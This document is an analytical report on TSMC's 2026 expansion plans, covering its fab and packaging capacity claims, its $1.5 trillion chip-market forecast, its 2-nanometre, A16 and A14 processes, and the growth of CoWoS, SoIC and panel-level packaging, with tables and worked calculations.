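Kevin Zhang, who heads business development and global sales, said smartphones drove the chip industry's growth over the past decade and AI will drive it over the next. According to his data, half of the growth in 2026 comes from training AI models and half from inference, which means running trained models for users. He expects inference to be far ahead by 2030, the Taipei Times reported. He also promoted COUPE, TSMC's technology for connecting chips with light, as the industry's next keyword after CoWoS, according to 聯合新聞網's *張曉強：AI推升半導體今年遠超1兆美元 COUPE將成CoWoS後新關鍵字*.

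Yuan Li-pen, a vice president for business development, said TSMC's newest CoWoS package, 5.5 times the reticle size, had reached a yield of more than 98%. Customers had submitted about 25 finished designs for 2-nanometre chips and were working on more than 70 others, according to *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026).

B.Z. Tien, the vice president who spoke about the factories, gave most of the capacity figures. *〈台積技術論壇〉擴產火力全開 全球18座晶圓廠同步建設* (魏, 2026) has the fullest account of his talk. The last column of the table shows what each claim implies over its whole period.

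| What grows | Claim | Start | End | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-nanometre capacity, including A16 | about 70% a year | 2026 | 2028 | 2.9 |
| 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre capacity combined | about 25% a year | 2022 | 2027 | 3.1 |
| Capacity for CoWoS and related 3D packaging | more than 80% a year | 2022 | 2027 | about 19 or more |
| 2-nanometre output compared with early 3-nanometre output | 45% higher | first year of 3 nm | first year of 2 nm | 1.45 |
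| Output of the first Arizona fab | 1.8-fold rise | 2025 | 2026 | 1.8 |
| Output of the first fab in Japan | 2.3 times as much | 2025 | 2026 | 2.3 |

Only the 2-nanometre growth rate covers a period entirely in the future. More than three of the five years covered by the packaging and 3-nanometre rates had passed by May 2026, so those two figures partly reflect capacity TSMC had already built.

The Taipei Times gave the CoWoS growth rate as 90%, which would multiply capacity by 25. Lee, 魏, and Chang and Chao all reported "more than 80%". That wording doesn't rule out 90%, but the lower figure is safer because Lee worked from TSMC's presentation materials.

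Tien also said that five 2-nanometre fabs would start up in 2026. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion, targets record five-fab ramp in 2026* (2026) had already reported this from the April symposium. These five fabs are phases in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung where production is beginning, and are distinct from the nine phases that TSMC plans to build in 2026.

### Nine phases, 18 plants and "nearly 20"

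Lee, reporting from Hsinchu, counts nine phases for 2026, while 魏 and Brown count 18 fabs and packaging plants under construction or newly begun. Five of the 18 are for packaging, and 12 are in Taiwan. The two counts are consistent if the larger one covers two years, since Tien said TSMC was building nine a year in 2025 and 2026. The 18 would then include the nine phases for 2026, so adding the two numbers would count those phases twice.

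The total of 18 also matches the projects Tien described. Twelve of the plants are in Taiwan, which leaves six abroad, and he described six unfinished overseas projects: the second, third and fourth fabs in Arizona, the first packaging plant there, the second fab in Japan and the fab in Germany. If those are the six, the 12 in Taiwan are eight wafer fabs and four of the five packaging plants.

This list doesn't fully fit the two-year explanation. The building for the second Arizona fab was complete by January 2026, so TSMC must have started it before 2025. Tien gave the figures without explaining how TSMC assigns a phase to a year. The company may count a phase in the year it fits out the building, or the total may match partly by coincidence.

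He listed four wafer fabs and two packaging plants in Taiwan for 2026, which leaves three of the nine phases for other countries. Two of those three are probably Arizona's fourth fab and its packaging plant, since Lee reported that TSMC expected to begin work on both that year. The third is less clear, but it could be the second Arizona fab again, where TSMC planned to start installing tools in the second half of 2026.

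The 12 "plants" in Taiwan are phases, and several share a site. 自由財經's *台積電馬年10座晶圓廠將「發爐」 英媒大力點讚* (2026) reported a British magazine's list of them in February. Fab 22 in Kaohsiung had five phases, ranging from early construction to full production. Two more phases at Fab 20 in Hsinchu were in early works, and TSMC planned four at Fab 25 in Taichung. People in the industry estimated that up to ten phases in Taiwan were under construction or preparing for production.

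Tien said the pace had doubled, from an average of four phases a year between 2017 and 2024 to nine. At those rates, TSMC built about 32 phases in those eight years and would add 18 more in two.

In its summary of the April talk, TechNode wrote that TSMC was doubling the pace of "advanced-node capacity expansion". That overstates the evidence, because the count includes packaging plants and conversions.

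In September Cliff Hou gave a much larger multiple at the Semicon Taiwan trade show, saying construction was four to five times its past scale, according to SBS's *TSMC "AI 수요 폭발로 전세계 20개 팹 건설…그래도 부족* (2026). That multiple seems to come from dividing the roughly 20 plants now under construction by the four or five that TSMC used to start each year. But a phase takes two to three years to build, so at four starts a year TSMC would have had eight to 12 under way at any time. Twenty is roughly double that, which agrees with Tien.

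Hou's total was about 20, with 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six overseas. Wei gave the same breakdown on the October earnings call, as 张 reported, and spoke of "nearly 20". That makes 18 or 19, at most one more than in May. The additional 3-nanometre fab in Tainan that TSMC announced in October did not change the figure, possibly because Hou had already included it in September.

Phases presumably leave the count when they are finished, so TSMC has to keep starting new ones to hold the total near 20.

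IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026) reported a total of 25 from the same September speech, also with 13 in Taiwan. That would leave 12 overseas, twice as many as Hou gave in SBS's account. The overseas count can reach 12 if it includes two fabs in Japan, one in Germany and everything TSMC plans in Arizona, which Capacity's *TSMC’s $1.5tn chip forecast signals decade of pressure* (2026) lists as six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. But the first fabs in Arizona and Japan are already running, and some of the others exist only as plans. Based on Wei's October figures, 18 or 19 is the better number for plants under construction.

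### The $1.5 trillion forecast

Zhang forecast that the world chip market would exceed $1.5 trillion in 2030, up from TSMC's earlier forecast of $1 trillion. AI and high-performance computing would make up 55% of it, or about $825 billion, smartphones 20%, and cars and connected devices 10% each, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI to drive semiconductor growth to US$1.5 trillion by 2030* (2026). He thought foundries alone could take in $500 billion. 聯合新聞網 put the AI share at about 50%, and 中評社's *台積電：AI助攻2030半導體產值1.5兆* (2026) put it at 40%. The 55% figure is in the materials Lee used, and TSMC repeated it in Shanghai and Yokohama. Zhang also said AI demand and rising memory prices would push the market far beyond $1 trillion in 2026, four years ahead of the old forecast.

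### Was the forecast the reason for the factories?

TSMC presented the forecast and the construction plan on the same day, but Lee listed them as separate points and did not present the forecast as a justification for the plan. According to the Taipei Times, TSMC attributed the faster expansion to customer demand. 魏 reports that Tien gave the same reason.

According to 中評社, Zhang said that the shift to inference would raise productivity and create economic value, which would support even larger investment in computing power. This is an argument for building data centres, and it applies to TSMC's factories only indirectly, through the chips those data centres would need.

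After the June symposium in Shanghai, unnamed people in the chip industry told reporters that TSMC had strengthened the industry's faith in AI and helped to rebut talk of a bubble (信報財經新聞, *AI丨台積電料全球半導體市場今年突破1萬億美元*, 2026). *Capacity* described TSMC's forecast as in effect a leading indicator of capital spending, though it was writing with network operators in mind.

The forecast is unlikely to have driven the plan. TSMC was already building nine phases a year in 2025, and it had set its 2026 budget and announced the 3-nanometre expansion before Nenni reported Zhang's forecast on 22 April.

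TSMC could have been using a higher market forecast internally before April, so the dates aren't conclusive. But later events point to the same conclusion. On 3 July Zhang gave the same $1.5 trillion figure in Yokohama, according to TechNews' *台積電：2030 年半導體市場將突破 1.5 兆美元* (2026). TSMC raised its 2026 budget by several billion dollars that month, while the published forecast remained unchanged.

The forecast is also a poor measure of the demand for TSMC's factories, because it covers the whole chip industry. That includes memory, which TSMC does not sell, although it makes the base dies for some HBM. Gartner (2026) published a breakdown in August:

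| Worldwide chip revenue ($ billion) | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 220 | 837 | 1,076 |
| Everything else | 589 | 718 | 864 |
| Total | 809 | 1,555 | 1,940 |

Memory accounts for 83% of the increase in chip revenue in 2026. Revenue from all other chips grows by 22%, while the total nearly doubles. Much of the memory increase comes from higher prices, which don't require extra wafers from TSMC. Higher memory prices can even reduce TSMC's orders by making phones and PCs more expensive.

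Gartner's total for 2026 is already above the level that TSMC forecast for 2030. *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026), the spring forecast from WSTS, the industry's statistics organisation, is also above it, at $1.51 trillion. An executive at SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment and materials, predicted more than $2 trillion by 2030, according to Focus Taiwan's *Global chip market to exceed US$2 trillion by 2030* (2026). None of these figures contradicts TSMC's forecast, which was for "more than" $1.5 trillion, but by the summer that forecast was low compared with the others.

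Even in April, the figure of $1.5 trillion by 2030 implied quite slow growth after 2026. Nenni reported a projection of about 45% growth for the industry, which he attributed mostly to chip prices. If that projection is for 2026, Gartner's 2025 total would rise to about $1.17 trillion. Reaching $1.5 trillion by 2030 would then take growth of only 6% a year, which would be a weak reason to expand 2-nanometre capacity by 70% a year.

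Zhang also said that chips made by TSMC brought its customers more than $350 billion of revenue in 2025, and that this would pass $1 trillion in four years. Even if the four years run to 2030, that means growth of about 23% a year, close to the nearly 25% a year that TSMC expects in its own revenue from 2024 to 2029.

The $500 billion forecast for foundries also fits that plan. If TSMC's revenue kept growing at 25% a year until 2030, it would reach about $344 billion, or 69% of the forecast foundry market.

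However, the $1 trillion for TSMC's customers is hard to reconcile with the $1.5 trillion for the whole industry. The two figures would leave less than $500 billion for memory and every other chip made elsewhere, but Gartner expects memory alone to bring in $837 billion in 2026. Either memory prices have to fall sharply by 2030 or the industry total is too low.

TSMC says its planning starts with customers. At the June shareholder meeting, Wei said he was confident about the next few years because of forecasts from customers and from their customers, 张 reported. He was not sure when the company's spending would level off.

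The 2-nanometre designs that Yuan counted are firmer evidence than a market forecast, because customers have already paid engineers to produce them. Customers take about as long to design for a new process as TSMC takes to build a fab, so TSMC can see many products coming before it has to commit to building. The number of designs doesn't show how many wafers each product will need. For that, TSMC depends on customers' sales forecasts, which it checks, for example, by sending staff to look at data-centre construction in the United States.

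### What TSMC did not disclose

Tien gave no monthly wafer figure for any node or site, and outside estimates of starting 2-nanometre capacity vary widely. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) also puts it near 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 but notes estimates as high as 140,000. At TSMC's forecast growth rate, the 50,000-wafer gap would widen to about 145,000 by 2028.

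At the symposium, Ray Wan, TSMC's director of Asia-Pacific business, said that customers in his region used more than 2.1 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2025, Focus Taiwan reported. That is about 12% of TSMC's total capacity of 17 million. The figure combines old and new processes, so it doesn't show how much advanced capacity those customers use.

TSMC gave no cost per site either. The $56 billion budget is a poor guide to what each of the nine phases will cost, though it averages about $6 billion per phase. Much of the year's money pays for tools in phases that TSMC began earlier, and the 2026 phases will need most of their tools in later years. The budget also covers mask-making and other items that aren't tied to a single phase.

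TSMC also did not say how it will divide the new capacity among its customers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much Nvidia, Apple or any other company has reserved, or how many of the new lines would stand idle if one large buyer cut its orders.

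## The 2-nanometre factories and the processes that follow

TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in the last quarter of 2025 and planned to have five factory phases making them within a year or so. Nenni called that pace unprecedented. The 2-nanometre process, N2, uses a new kind of transistor, so TSMC is still learning to make it while expanding production.

### A new transistor

A transistor is a switch. The voltage on its gate determines whether current flows through a strip of silicon called the channel. As transistors shrink, the gate controls the channel less well, and current leaks through even when the switch is off.

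TSMC's 3-nanometre process uses FinFETs, in which the channel is an upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. With N2, the company switched to nanosheets (周, 2026, *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*). The channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. Control from all sides reduces leakage and lets the transistor work at a lower voltage. Designers can also choose wide sheets for speed or narrow ones to save power, whereas with FinFETs they could only add or remove whole fins.

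According to 魏, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, Y.P. Chyn, said at a ceremony in Kaohsiung in March 2025 that N2 chips would run 10–15% faster than 3-nanometre chips at the same power, or use 25–30% less power at the same speed. Customers can take either gain or some of each. The power saving is more useful to a data centre with a fixed electricity supply, because it lets the centre run 33–43% more chips at the same speed.

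### Power from the back of the wafer

In N2, as in earlier processes, the layers of metal wiring above the transistors carry both signals and power. According to 李 in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*, this makes the two kinds of wire compete for space and causes voltage to drop on the way to the transistors, because thin wires have a high resistance.

A16 moves the power wires to the back of the wafer, leaving the front for signals. Vertical contacts connect the power wires directly to the two ends of each transistor's channel. TSMC calls this arrangement Super Power Rail. Compared with N2P, an improved version of N2, A16 runs 8–10% faster at the same power or uses 15–20% less power at the same speed. It is also 8–10% denser, according to 황 (2026) in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*.

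AI chips benefit most because they draw large currents, and the voltage lost in a wire equals the current multiplied by the resistance. In an invented example, an AI chip of 800 square millimetres draws 800 watts at 0.8 volts, which requires 1,000 amperes. If its power wiring has a resistance of 40 millionths of an ohm, it loses 0.04 volts, or 5% of the supply voltage.

A phone chip of 100 square millimetres that draws 8 watts needs 10 amperes. It has an eighth of the AI chip's area and therefore about an eighth as many parallel power wires, so its resistance is eight times higher. Even so, it loses only 0.0032 volts, or 0.4% of the supply voltage. Halving the resistance would recover 2.5% of that voltage in the AI chip and 0.2% in the phone chip.

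TSMC recommends A16 for high-performance products with complex signal routes and dense power networks, 魏 reported in October 2025. A year later, Wei said that some AI accelerators may use backside power but iPhones do not, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍*. An analyst asked whether scarce electricity would persuade more customers to adopt backside power. Wei said no, because the choice depends on the product, 周 reported.

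Backside power also makes more work for TSMC, which has to process both sides of the wafer, and for customers, who often have to rework their designs. According to 李, TSMC tried to limit the redesign work by keeping the front of A16 close to N2P. The similarity may also let TSMC use many of the same tools for both, which would explain why it counts A16 as part of its 2-nanometre capacity.

### Five phases, two cities

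Hou told the April symposium that two of the five phases are in Hsinchu and three are in Kaohsiung. The Hsinchu site, Fab 20, is next to TSMC's global research and development centre, TrendForce reported. Fab 22 is in Kaohsiung, near the other end of the island.

TSMC starts new nodes in Taiwan to keep them close to its research teams, which matters most early in a ramp. The first wafers from a new process contain many faulty chips. Engineers have to trace the faults to one of thousands of steps, change that step and wait for new wafers to come through. This goes faster when the researchers who developed the step can visit the production line. Only Fab 20 is next door to the researchers, but they can still reach Kaohsiung much more easily than Arizona.

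Starting in five places produces more wafers, which give engineers more data on what goes wrong, and TSMC uses a common manufacturing platform to share improvements between fabs, according to Tom's Hardware. But a fault discovered late could affect wafers at every site.

TSMC built the Kaohsiung phases quickly. At the March 2025 ceremony, it was installing tools in the first phase, had just raised the final beam of the second and was building the frame of the third. If these are the three phases that Hou meant, the third will have gone from an unfinished frame to volume production in at most 21 months.

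Chyn put the total investment in Fab 22's five phases at more than NT$1.5 trillion, or about NT$300 billion per phase. That is roughly 30% more than the average cost of a phase at Fab 18 in Tainan. Inflation may explain some of the difference, but the higher cost fits Huang's statement that 2-nanometre capacity is substantially more expensive to build.

### The claim of 45% more output

In his April talk, Hou forecast 45% more first-year output than from the 3-nanometre process, according to both Focus Taiwan and Nenni.

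The comparison is with 2023, when 3-nanometre production had only just started and the chip market was in a downturn. N2 production began in the fourth quarter of 2025, so its first year could end in September 2026 or, if TSMC means the calendar year, in December. Output rises each quarter during a steep ramp, so including the last quarter of 2026 could change the result considerably.

Outside estimates of capacity cannot settle the question, because they concern how much TSMC could make each month at the end of the year, while Hou's claim is about how much it makes over a whole year. Tom's Hardware's estimate of 90,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 also relies on the 45% claim, so it is not an independent check. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) gave 90,000 too, citing Taiwanese press reports about plans that TSMC had shared with suppliers. TrendForce reported nearly 100,000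 by the end of 2026, and TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) gave a similar figure.

### What growth of 70% a year means

Growth of 70% a year would bring 2-nanometre capacity in 2028 to 2.89 times its 2026 level. If capacity more than doubles in 2027, as Wei expected in October, it would grow by less than 45% in 2028, unless TSMC has raised its planned total for 2028 since May. Doubling in 2027 and then growing by 70% would bring capacity to 3.4 times the 2026 level.

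Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that Wei was talking about annual capacity, the number of wafers TSMC can process over a whole year. During a ramp, annual capacity grows at a different rate from monthly capacity at the end of the year, so even growth of 45% in 2028 would not necessarily mean that TSMC was slowing down.

The table shows one possible path. It uses 정's estimates of 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 110,000 in mid-2027. The starting level of 20,000 and the level of 130,000 at the end of 2027 are assumptions, and the 2028 figures follow from the 70% rate.

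| Year | Wafers a month at start | Wafers a month at end | Monthly average | Wafers in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20,000 | 90,000 | 55,000 | 660,000 |
| 2027 | 90,000 | 130,000 | 110,000 | 1.32 million |
| 2028 | 130,000 | 188,000 | 159,000 | 1.91 million |

Annual capacity doubles in 2027 and grows by 45% in 2028. But monthly capacity at the end of the year grows by about 44% in 2027 and 45% in 2028, so TSMC adds more monthly capacity in 2028 than in 2027.

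In this example, TSMC would end 2028 with a capacity of about 190,000 wafers a month if the 70% rate applies to annual capacity, or 260,000 if it applies to monthly capacity at the end of each year. The reports of the symposium talks do not specify which TSMC meant.

### Evidence from the first year

N2 made up 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. If wafers brought in about 85% of total revenue, as they did in 2025, N2 revenue rose from about $1.0 billion to $3.2 billion. That increase would be about two-fifths of the growth in all wafer revenue. The shares are rounded and N2 wafers cost more than older ones, so the number of wafers may have grown at a different rate.

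TSMC's inventory also rose and then fell. It increased from 80 days in the first quarter to 87 in the second, which TSMC attributed mainly to N2 in July. 张 reported that it then fell to 82 days in the third quarter as the company shipped more wafers. A successful ramp should produce this pattern, because wafers spend months in the fab before TSMC can sell them. The new node also temporarily lowered the company's profit margin.

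According to Brown, Tien said in May that N2's yield was higher than 3-nanometre yield had been at the same stage. Brown's account includes no percentage, so the comparison does not show what share of N2 chips work. Chang and Chao mentioned reports that Samsung's 2-nanometre yield was in the mid-50s per cent, but yields for different chips are not directly comparable.

Size makes a large difference. A simple model gives the share of working chips as

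yield ≈ e^(−AD)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82% of phone chips of one square centimetre would work, but only 18% of AI chips of the full reticle size. Halving the number of defects would raise these yields to 90% and 42%. The phone customer would get a tenth more chips, while the AI customer would get more than twice as many. Real AI chips do better than the model suggests because designers include spare circuits, but large chips still gain the most as a process matures.

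In May, TSMC counted about 25 finished customer designs for N2 and more than 70 in progress. Many of these should need wafers in 2027 and 2028, when most of the new capacity arrives. Chyn predicted in 2025 that N2 would attract more finished designs in its first two years than the 3-nanometre process did. The May count is consistent with that prediction, but confirming it would require the equivalent 3-nanometre figure.

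### Where A16 stands

TSMC planned to start A16 production in the second half of 2026, and Tien said in May that the plan was on track. In August, 황 and 李 cited Taiwanese reports that TSMC had finished developing and validating the process and would begin volume production in the fourth quarter. On 11 November, *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026) still described A16 as a 2026 target that had not yet produced revenue.

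After the October earnings call, 周 wrote that A16 would be ready in the second half of the year but that volumes would depend on customers' product cycles. TSMC could therefore have the process ready on time and still sell few A16 wafers until customers launch the AI chips designed for A16.

Intel was already shipping chips with backside power on its 18A process, according to Sean. This casts doubt on 李's suggestion that a fourth-quarter start would make TSMC the first company with experience of the technology at scale. Samsung plans to introduce backside power in 2027.

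### A14 and its successors

Among TSMC's next processes, A16 belongs to the 2-nanometre family, while A13 and A12 are variants of A14.

| Process | Main change | Stated gain | Planned volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | Backside power | 8–10% faster or 15–20% less power than N2P | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| A14 | Second-generation nanosheets | 10–15% faster or 25–30% less power than N2, and close to 20% denser | 2028 |
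| A13 | Smaller version of A14 | About 6% less area than A14 | 2029 |
| A12 | A14 with backside power | No figure given | 2029 |

A14's gains in speed and power over N2 are the same as those Chyn gave for N2 over the 3-nanometre process. If TSMC achieves both sets of gains, an A14 chip would use about half as much power as a 3-nanometre chip running at the same speed.

In November TSMC gave a smaller power saving, 23%, and a 50% improvement in energy efficiency. The two figures have different baselines, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026). The 23% saving is relative to N2P with NanoFlex, a set of design options that already makes N2P 12% more efficient, and the 50% improvement is relative to N2P without NanoFlex. Using 23% less power for the same work is a 30% gain in efficiency. Combined with the 12% from NanoFlex, that makes a gain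 of about 46% (1.12 × 1.30 ≈ 1.46), close to TSMC's 50%.

A14 also increases the density of SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, which had been shrinking slowly. Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P* reported a 28% increase, compared with 11% for N2 and 6% for the 3-nanometre process N3E. AI chips benefit because they can keep more data close to their computing circuits.

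Development seems to be on schedule. In July Wei reported a yield of close to 90% on a 256-megabit SRAM test chip. Such chips help engineers find defects, but they are simpler than a finished processor, so their yield is a poor guide to that of a large AI chip. By November, TSMC had a design kit ready for customers to start work on products. It plans trial production in the second half of 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028.

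Wei said in October that customers were more active on A14 than they had been on N2 at the same stage, and he expected A14 to become the larger node. Early interest is weaker evidence of demand than finished product designs, but TSMC has to start building before those designs are finished.

Fab 25 in Taichung will be the main site for A14, according to TrendForce, and volume production there should begin in 2028. The next two phases at Fab 20 in Hsinchu will also make chips on processes beyond 2 nanometres.

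A10 follows A13 and A12. TSMC has cut its development time from 28 months to 22, according to *TSMC ускорила разработку 1-нм техпроцесса на полгода* (2026). Taiwan's science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, said that a plant planned for the Tainan science park could make A10 chips.

### The next generation of EUV

张 reported that TSMC plans to adopt High-NA EUV, the next generation of lithography machines, in 2030. NA, or numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The smallest feature a machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by the NA. High-NA machines use the same wavelength as today's but raise the NA from 0.33 to 0.55, so they can print features about 40% smaller in one exposure.

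The machines expose only half the usual area at once, so an AI chip of the full reticle size needs two exposures that line up precisely. Wei said in July that TSMC had included the smaller exposure area in its cost calculations. In October he said the company planned to move to 12-inch masks in 2031. These larger masks, which carry the chip's pattern, could restore the full exposure area.

When an analyst suggested that TSMC was falling behind competitors, Wei replied that adopting High-NA EUV machines later was not a disadvantage. He expected the technology to be mature by 2030 and cheap enough for volume production. On that schedule, A14, A13 and A12 will start production on current EUV machines, so TSMC's expansion up to 2029 does not depend on High-NA.

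## Advanced packaging capacity

Extra 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre wafers help an AI customer only if someone can package the chips. On TSMC's July earnings call, Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". TSMC was already expanding capacity for its two main packaging methods, CoWoS and SoIC, faster than its 2-nanometre capacity.

### How CoWoS joins a processor to its memory

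An AI processor constantly fetches data from memory, so its speed depends heavily on how many wires run between the two. Each stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, has 2,048 data lines, so a package with 20 stacks needs about 41,000. Most chips sit on an organic substrate, a small circuit board made of resin. According to SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki*, this substrate has no room for wiring that dense. CoWoS adds an interposer, a connecting layer with much finer wires, between the chips and the substrate.

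The name, Chip on Wafer on Substrate, follows the order of the work, which WikiChip describes in outline:

1. TSMC makes the interposers on a silicon wafer of their own. It prints several layers of wiring and fills deep vertical holes with copper, which will carry signals and power through the silicon.
2. Testers pick out working processors and HBM stacks, because one bad chip can ruin the whole package.
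3. Machines place the processors and HBM stacks side by side on the interposer wafer. Micro-bumps, solder contacts about 30 to 60 micrometres apart, join them to it.
4. TSMC grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper in the holes shows, adds larger solder bumps there and cuts the wafer into modules.
5. Each module goes onto a substrate, whose wiring spreads the contacts far enough apart for a circuit board.

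TSMC has made this version, CoWoS-S, since 2012, with silicon interposers up to 3.3 times the reticle size. CoWoS-R, in volume production since 2023, replaces the silicon with thin layers of wiring. CoWoS-L combines the two by putting small pieces of silicon only where chips need the densest connections. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin processors need CoWoS-L, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology set for fab rollout this year*.

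A processor designed for HBM cannot use ordinary memory mounted on a circuit board, because its contacts are too close together for the board and its memory circuits work only with HBM.

### Stacking with SoIC and linking with light

In the densest form of SoIC, TSMC stacks chips by pressing two very flat surfaces together so that their copper contacts fuse. This form uses no solder because the contacts are so close together that solder bumps would touch each other.

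SoIC has 56 times the connection density of 2015 CoWoS and five times its energy efficiency, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. Halving the spacing between connections quadruples their density, so a reduction from 45 to 6 micrometres would produce this gain: (45 ÷ 6)² ≈ 56. A square millimetre would then fit about 28,000 connections instead of 500. TSMC plans to reduce the spacing to 4.5 micrometres for A14 chips stacked on N2 chips, which 聯合新聞網 expects to be ready in 2029. That would allow about 49,000 connections per square millimetre.

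Designers often use both methods in the same product. They can stack processors with SoIC and then use CoWoS to place the stack next to HBM, so the product needs capacity on both lines. Nvidia plans to use 3D stacking in its Feynman processors, according to Tom's Hardware.

COUPE, TSMC's optical link, also uses stacking, with an electronic chip on top of a photonic one that converts electrical signals into light and back. Copper connections waste more energy as data rates and distances grow, a problem in data centres where thousands of processors work together. According to TrendForce, TSMC says COUPE is four times as energy-efficient as copper and has a tenth of the delay. The first product, a device that sends 200 gigabits per second, entered production in 2026. In July Wei said output would now ramp up and COUPE would become fairly important in the next few years, but he gave no revenue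 figure.

### What growth of 80% or 90% a year means

Tom's Hardware, working from TSMC's presentations, reported that SoIC capacity would grow 90% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 25-fold. CoWoS capacity, growing 80% a year, would increase about 19-fold. In May, Chang and Chao reported "more than 80 percent" for both, which is consistent with 90% for SoIC. The Taipei Times gave 90% for CoWoS, possibly because it used the SoIC rate.

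SoIC's growth looks less dramatic when measured in wafers. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the Zhunan site could approach 10,000 SoIC wafers a month and that a plant in Chiayi may add 12,000. If those 22,000 wafers were TSMC's entire monthly SoIC capacity in 2027, 25-fold growth would imply a starting capacity of fewer than 900 a month.

Outside estimates for CoWoS are higher and easier to check against TSMC's growth rate. The first three figures below come from Tom's Hardware, and the last is market talk reported by Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

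| Year | CoWoS wafers a month | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 35,000 | – | – |
| End of 2025 | 80,000 | 45,000 | 129% |
| End of 2026 (target) | 130,000 | 50,000 | 63% |
| 2027 (reported) | at least 200,000 | 70,000 | 54% |

Capacity rises 5.7-fold over the three years, close to the 5.8-fold increase that 80% annual growth would produce. The annual growth rate falls, but TSMC adds more wafers of monthly capacity each year than the year before. Working back from 200,000 wafers a month at 80% a year gives a starting capacity of about 10,600 a month in 2022.

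Packaging capacity has grown about as fast as TSMC's figure for accelerator wafers. The wafer figure rises elevenfold from 2022 to 2026, while packaging capacity, at 80% a year, rises 10.5-fold. TSMC did not report a CoWoS shortage until 2023. If packaging capacity was sufficient in 2022, it should still be roughly in balance with accelerator wafers.

There are two likely reasons it did not. The elevenfold figure may leave out orders that TSMC could not fill. It also counts only wafers for the accelerator chips. HBM stacks take up space on the interposer too, so a customer who adds memory needs more CoWoS capacity without ordering more processor wafers.

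### Larger packages, fewer per wafer

CoWoS capacity in wafers also overstates the growth in finished packages, because the packages are getting larger. TSMC's roadmap runs as follows:

| Package | Size in reticles | HBM stacks | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | 5.5 | up to 12 | In production |
| CoWoS | about 9 | – | In development, planned for 2027 |
| CoWoS | 14 | 20 | 2028 |
| CoWoS | more than 14 | 24 | 2029 |
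| System on Wafer with HBM | more than 40 | up to 64 | 2029 |

TSMC has expanded the plan since 2024, when it intended to reach only 8 reticles in 2027, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Readies 8x Reticle Super Carrier Interposer For Next-Gen Chips*. In October 2026, Wei said the 9-reticle and 14-reticle versions were still in development, 张 reported.

Fewer interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer as their size increases. A square interposer of 5.5 reticles has an area of 4,719 square millimetres and sides of 68.7 mm. Nine fit in a three-by-three grid, whose diagonal of 291 mm is just under the wafer's diameter. At 14 reticles, the sides are 109.6 mm, and even a two-by-two grid does not fit because its diagonal would be 310 mm.

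| Interposer | Length of side | Number per wafer | Share of wafer area used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 53.2 mm | 16 | 64% |
| 5.5 reticles | 68.7 mm | 9 | 60% |
| 14 reticles | 109.6 mm | 2, or 3 if staggered | 34% or 51% |

A line that processes 10,000 wafers a month could therefore make 90,000 packages of 5.5 reticles but only 20,000 to 30,000 of 14 reticles, before any losses. If TSMC expanded the line by 80% and all its customers moved to the larger size, monthly output would still fall from 90,000 packages to between 36,000 and 54,000.

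Customers would still get more computing power, because each larger package holds about two and a half times as much silicon. Total interposer area is a fairer measure than the number of packages, but it also grows more slowly than the number of wafers. In the same example, the area would rise 53% with three interposers per wafer and only 2% with two.

Large packages are also one reason TSMC needs so many packaging wafers. The 14-reticle version should hold about ten large processor chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *英特爾9倍光罩封裝啟動首批生產 三家記憶體廠HBM通過驗證*. At 60 full-size chips per wafer, each wafer that a new fab produces for these accelerators would supply six packages, which need two or three CoWoS wafers.

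Yield also becomes more important for larger packages, because when a package fails, the working chips in it are usually lost too. At the 98% yield TSMC reported for its 5.5-reticle package, one package in 50 fails. The 14-reticle package will have more chips and connections that can fail, and each failure will waste more silicon and memory.

### Panels instead of wafers

CoPoS (Chip on Panel on Substrate) uses a rectangular panel instead of a round wafer as the carrier, so that square interposers can fill it to the corners. The processors and HBM are still made elsewhere and placed side by side.

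A 300 mm square panel would hold four of the 14-reticle interposers, compared with two or three on a 300 mm wafer. A hypothetical 330 mm square panel would hold nine, at least three times as many as the wafer, with only 54% more area. A real panel would need some margin at the edges, and TSMC would need new machines to handle it. Large, thin panels are also difficult to keep flat as they heat up and cool down.

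Wei has presented CoPoS mainly as a way to control cost. On TSMC's April call, he said the company was building a pilot line and expected production "a couple of years later". *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) reported in June that TSMC was speeding up the work. In July, Wei said a new packaging line, probably the CoPoS pilot line, needed about another year to mature.

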